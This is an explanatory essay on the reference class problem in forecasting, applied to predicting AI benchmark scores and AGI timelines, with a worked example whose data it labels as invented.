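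The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its name. In 1949 he recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For the invented benchmark of long office tasks, the base rate was 40% among all 100 past benchmarks (with a standard error of about 5 percentage points), 70% among the 30 recent ones (about 8 points) and 25% among the four that were both recent and made of long tasks (about 22 points). Reichenbach gave no threshold for how reliable the statistics must be, so his rule doesn't settle which of these classes to use.

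The mathematician James Franklin argues in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010) that a forecaster should narrow a class only by relevant features, meaning those correlated with the outcome. For example, a house's price can be predicted better from its number of bathrooms than from its street number, which is irrelevant. The ideal class contains every past case that shares all the relevant features of the new case.

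Often nobody has data on the class that combines the relevant traits. Franklin borrows an imaginary example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, Jones is a Texan philosopher, and nobody knows how many Texan philosophers are millionaires. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two figures unsolved. That leaves people arguing about whether being a Texan or a philosopher matters more to wealth.

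Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that changing one's theory of probability doesn't help, because the problem affects every theory informative enough to guide decisions. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. Jones, for example, then has one probability of being rich given that he is a Texan and another given that he is a philosopher, and the two don't contradict each other. But Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem, since someone who has to bet on whether Jones is rich still needs a single probability.

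### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a curve

Lawyers face this problem when each side brings its own statistics. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the law professor Edward Cheng imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, so that her risk without the spill looks low. The company compares her with smokers. Cheng argues that a court can treat the choice between these classes as the familiar statistical problem of choosing between a simple curve and a complicated one. A very narrow class is like a curve that passes through every data point, because both fit noise as if it were a pattern.

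Statisticians have formulas for this trade-off, and the one Cheng recommends is the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of rates the forecaster estimates, and $L$ is the probability of the observed results under those rates. Lower scores are better, so each extra rate has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. The table applies the formula to the invented benchmarks.

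| How the forecaster divides the 100 benchmarks | Rates | AIC | Forecast for the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 136.6 | 40% |
| Long tasks, other tasks | 2 | 136.6 | 20% |
| Recent, older | 2 | 122.5 | 70% |
| Recent with long tasks, other recent, older | 3 | 120.4 | 25% |

The criterion clearly favours separating recent benchmarks from older ones, but it is much less help with task length. The three-way division has the best score by only two points, and its forecast depends on four benchmarks. If one more of those four had passed, the division by date would have scored best, and the recommended forecast would have been 73% instead of 25%. The formula is also an approximation that works best with many cases.

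The method ranks the classes that someone has proposed, and Cheng doesn't claim that it finds the best possible one. A ranking is enough for a court with two parties, but a forecaster working alone can keep proposing classes until one gets a good score. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that criteria of this kind can't prevent overfitting if people design their models after seeing the data, or consider many models without a positive reason for each. The criterion also can't choose between reference classes for the arrival of AGI, because there are no completed cases from which to calculate $L$.

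Choosing is easier when a forecaster makes many predictions of the same kind. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, suggest collecting the cases on which two models disagree substantially. If one model gives those cases an average chance of 70% and the other 40%, the actual rate can't be close to both, so at least one model is wrong there and its owner can correct it. Someone who forecasts a hundred benchmarks a year can do this, but someone who forecasts only the date of AGI can't.

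### When do past cases count as alike?

Statisticians have a precise way to say that cases are alike, which is to call them exchangeable if the order of their results carries no information. Laplace's rule of succession assumes exchangeability, because it uses only the number of successes and failures.

The 100 invented benchmarks fail the test. Randomly shuffling their dates would put 21 or more of the 40 passes among the 30 most recent benchmarks only about eight times in 100,000. The dates are therefore informative, and a forecaster who pools all 100 benchmarks ignores that information. The new case must also be interchangeable with the past ones, which no test on past data can establish.

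If cases aren't exchangeable, it may still be possible to correct for the differences. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible for causal effects. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if one can calculate it for a new setting from experiments in the old setting and observations in the new one. Suppose a drug cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In a trial city where half the patients are young, it cures 40%. If the new city differs only in its age mix, the forecaster reweights the results:

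$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is a cure, $do(x)$ means that doctors give the drug, $z$ is the age group, and the star marks the new city. If a quarter of the patients there are young, the drug should cure 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of them.

Some visible differences between populations don't need correcting. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case where two populations have the same mix of ages but differ in something that merely reflects age. For example, more people might wear reading glasses in one city because eye tests are free there. The result of a drug trial in one city then applies unchanged to the other, and reweighting it by glasses use would introduce an error. But if the drug works differently on people of the same age in the two cities, and nobody knows why, the trial result from one city can't be used to work out the drug's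 effect in the other.

The same reasoning applies to AI. The hypothetical model with a one-hour time horizon succeeded on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, so it would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. In a job where four-fifths of the tasks take four hours and the rest take 15 minutes, it would succeed on 34%. But that estimate is right only if task length is the only difference that matters. If the job also depends on judgment that no computer can check, where METR found models much weaker, someone has to measure performance on the job itself.

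Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers list "threats" to carrying a result over but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it, because threats are safer to cite. The carry-over conditions are an informal attempt to state such assumptions. The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects a similar complaint by Pearl in a review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), arguing that statisticians already had tools for differences between populations, including multilevel models. Erdil and Sevilla's speedrunning model is a multilevel model in which each game has its own slope, estimated partly from the other games' data. Such models work when there are data from many groups. A causal diagram can show that a result won't carry over before anyone collects data.

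### Experiments on choosing comparisons

Most people who forecast by comparison use whatever past case comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined procedure in which experts listed past situations similar to the one in question, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then worked out the forecast, so the experts couldn't quietly drop an analogy after seeing which forecast it supported.

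The test used eight conflicts whose outcomes were known. Experts without the procedure picked the right outcome 32% of the time. That is hardly better than guessing, which INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* puts at 28%. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. This last group may also have known more about that kind of conflict, so their higher accuracy may not be due entirely to the procedure.

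Later tests also found a benefit, though a smaller one for individuals. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the uptake of two government schemes, one of which offered students up to €400 towards a laptop. Twenty experts used a simplified version of the procedure and made the final forecast themselves. They were 8.4% more accurate than twenty who had no procedure. Those using the simplified version could think of only about one analogy each, and those with two or three tended to do better. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback were 27% more accurate than the unaided group. Five who discussed their analogies over a meal were 54.4% more accurate than the unaided group, but they were a single group answering five questions, and Green and Armstrong had found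 that collaboration didn't help.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, disguised a real space mission and had 55 people with some expertise forecast its results. Analogies again helped, and helped more when people pooled them in groups. The paper also cites Armstrong and Green's review of ten comparisons, in which structured analogies cut errors by 40% on average. Armstrong and Green were reviewing their own method, and none of these experiments involved AI.

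Green and Armstrong's work also shows how the method can go wrong. They collected 26 past "alarms" as analogies for concern about global warming and coded how each had turned out. Gelman's *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) checks two he knew well. They had coded the warning about radon gas in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon prevents cancer, although the usual view is that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. A reader noticed that they had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate. A fixed rule for turning analogies into a forecast does little to prevent bias if the people choosing and coding the analogies already lean one way.

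### "Taboo Outside View"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed that AI forecasters stop using the term "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* lists the things people had been calling by that name, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. One forecaster's model of AI timelines appears on both that list and a matching list for the inside view. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. The other uses benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting tournaments.

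Kokotajlo argues that the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He therefore thinks it is backwards to claim, as someone quoted at the start of his essay does, that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. He doesn't object to reference classes themselves, and he praises Davidson's use of four classes, with data for each, as a proper one. He asks forecasters to name the method they are using so that others can ask which class they chose and why.

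Some critics thought that renaming the method wouldn't be enough, because people could still pick whichever class gave the answer they wanted, call the result reference class forecasting, and dismiss anyone who argued from the details. They noted that in the successful experiments, the new cases were nearly the same as the old ones, such as how late someone finishes their Christmas shopping each year. Their rule of thumb was that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from each other. By that standard, grouping AGI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions is an analogy.

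Defenders replied that the difference is one of degree. Even someone who predicts this year's shopping from the last ten years assumes this year will be like the others, and every forecasting method is open to wishful thinking. They also pointed to loose classes that had been useful. When people argued that AI had reached insect intelligence and would soon reach human intelligence, it helped to know that researchers had made the insect comparison decades earlier about much weaker systems.

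A later reviewer of the essay wanted to keep the term because it marks a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Another thought a permanent ban went too far and preferred asking people to be more precise. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by the ban. The precise terms are more useful in practice. If a forecaster says "none of these 11 technologies took less than 20 years" instead of "the outside view says 2050," listeners have a list they can check.

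### Using several classes at once

The phrase "the reference class" can mislead because it suggests that there is only one. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI models to forecast events, instructs them to begin with the base rate for "the relevant reference class". A prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instead calls for several classes and an average weighted by how informative each one is.

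One argument for averaging forecasts is that, under squared-error scoring, the error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the separate errors. The three original forecasts for the invented benchmark were 40%, 70% and 20%, with a mean of 43%. If a model passes, the mean forecast has an error of 0.32, while the three forecasts have an average error of 0.36. If none passes, the errors are 0.19 and 0.23. A forecaster with no reason to prefer one class will therefore do better, on average, by combining them than by picking one at random. Using the best of the three classes would do better still if the forecaster could identify it in advance.

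The weights given to reference classes may matter less than expected. *Model complexity* describes a 1979 paper in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that giving every variable the same weight often predicts as well as calculating the best weights. Equal weighting works only if all the variables are relevant, and it helps if the classes go wrong for different reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats Davidson's priors as a useful check for this reason, since models that rely on technical details of AI may share errors.

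An average can also describe a future that nobody expects, as with Todd's forecasts that fall halfway between the older and the faster pace of AI progress. A forecast is more useful if it gives the range as well as the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a new benchmark contains 200 accounting tasks that each take a person several hours. The best model scores 20%, and a forecaster wants to predict the best score a year from now. All the data here are invented. There are three candidate classes:

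- 60 earlier AI benchmarks of all kinds
- seven earlier benchmarks made of long computer tasks
- the spread of earlier software among accounting firms

The forecaster first applies the carry-over conditions. Software uptake fails the condition on quantity because it counts firms, not tasks, and the condition on cause because it grows when managers buy software. The two sets of benchmarks measure the right quantity and have the same upper limit once the forecaster converts scores to log-odds. Using either set also assumes that a calendar year will bring roughly as much research and spending as before. The sets differ mainly in cause, since scores on many of the 60 rose because models learned more facts, while scores on the seven rose because models became better at working through many steps, which the accounting tasks require.

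The forecaster next runs a backtest on the five latest benchmarks of long tasks, predicting how much each record rose in a year using only results available when that year began. The first prediction from the narrow class therefore depends on just two earlier benchmarks.

| Test | Actual gain in log-odds | All benchmarks | Long computer tasks | Software uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
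| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Average error | | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

Software uptake gets no weight because it failed two of the conditions and did worst in the backtest. An equal average of all three classes would have an error of 0.83. An equal average of the two benchmark classes has an error of 0.51, and giving the long tasks two-thirds of the weight lowers it to 0.48. Five tests are too few to distinguish either of those two figures from 0.50. The forecaster chooses two-thirds because the long tasks share the cause of change, and keeps the broad class because seven cases are too few to rely on alone.

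For the coming year, the broad class implies a log-odds gain of 1.5 and the narrow class 2.3, so the weighted gain is 2.03. Starting from 20%, the weighted gain gives a score of 66%, compared with 53% using the broad class alone and 71% using the narrow class alone.

The weighted forecast's largest miss in the backtest was 1.0. If the new error is exchangeable with the five old ones, it has a one in six chance of being the largest, so a range of 1.0 either way, from 41% to 84%, should contain the result about five times in six. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the forecaster chose the weights after seeing the same five errors. A burst like the one on FrontierMath Tier 4 would land far outside the range.

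The forecaster should write down in advance what would change the weights on the reference classes. If the next three benchmarks of long tasks all gain about 1.5, the broad class should get at least half the weight. If they all gain more than 2.3, it should get little or none. If the forecaster learns that people will grade the accounting tasks on judgment, the seven computer-checked benchmarks become much less relevant, and the forecaster needs results from other judgment tasks, even if there are only a few.

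Other discoveries would change the forecast but not the weights. If an audit finds that 30 of the 200 tasks have wrong answer keys, no model can be expected to score above 85%, and repeating the calculation on the other 170 tasks lowers the forecast from 66% to about 60%. A sharp cut in AI spending would make forecasts from both benchmark classes too optimistic. If a client instead asks how many accounting firms will use such a model next year, the software class, which received no weight, becomes the natural starting point.
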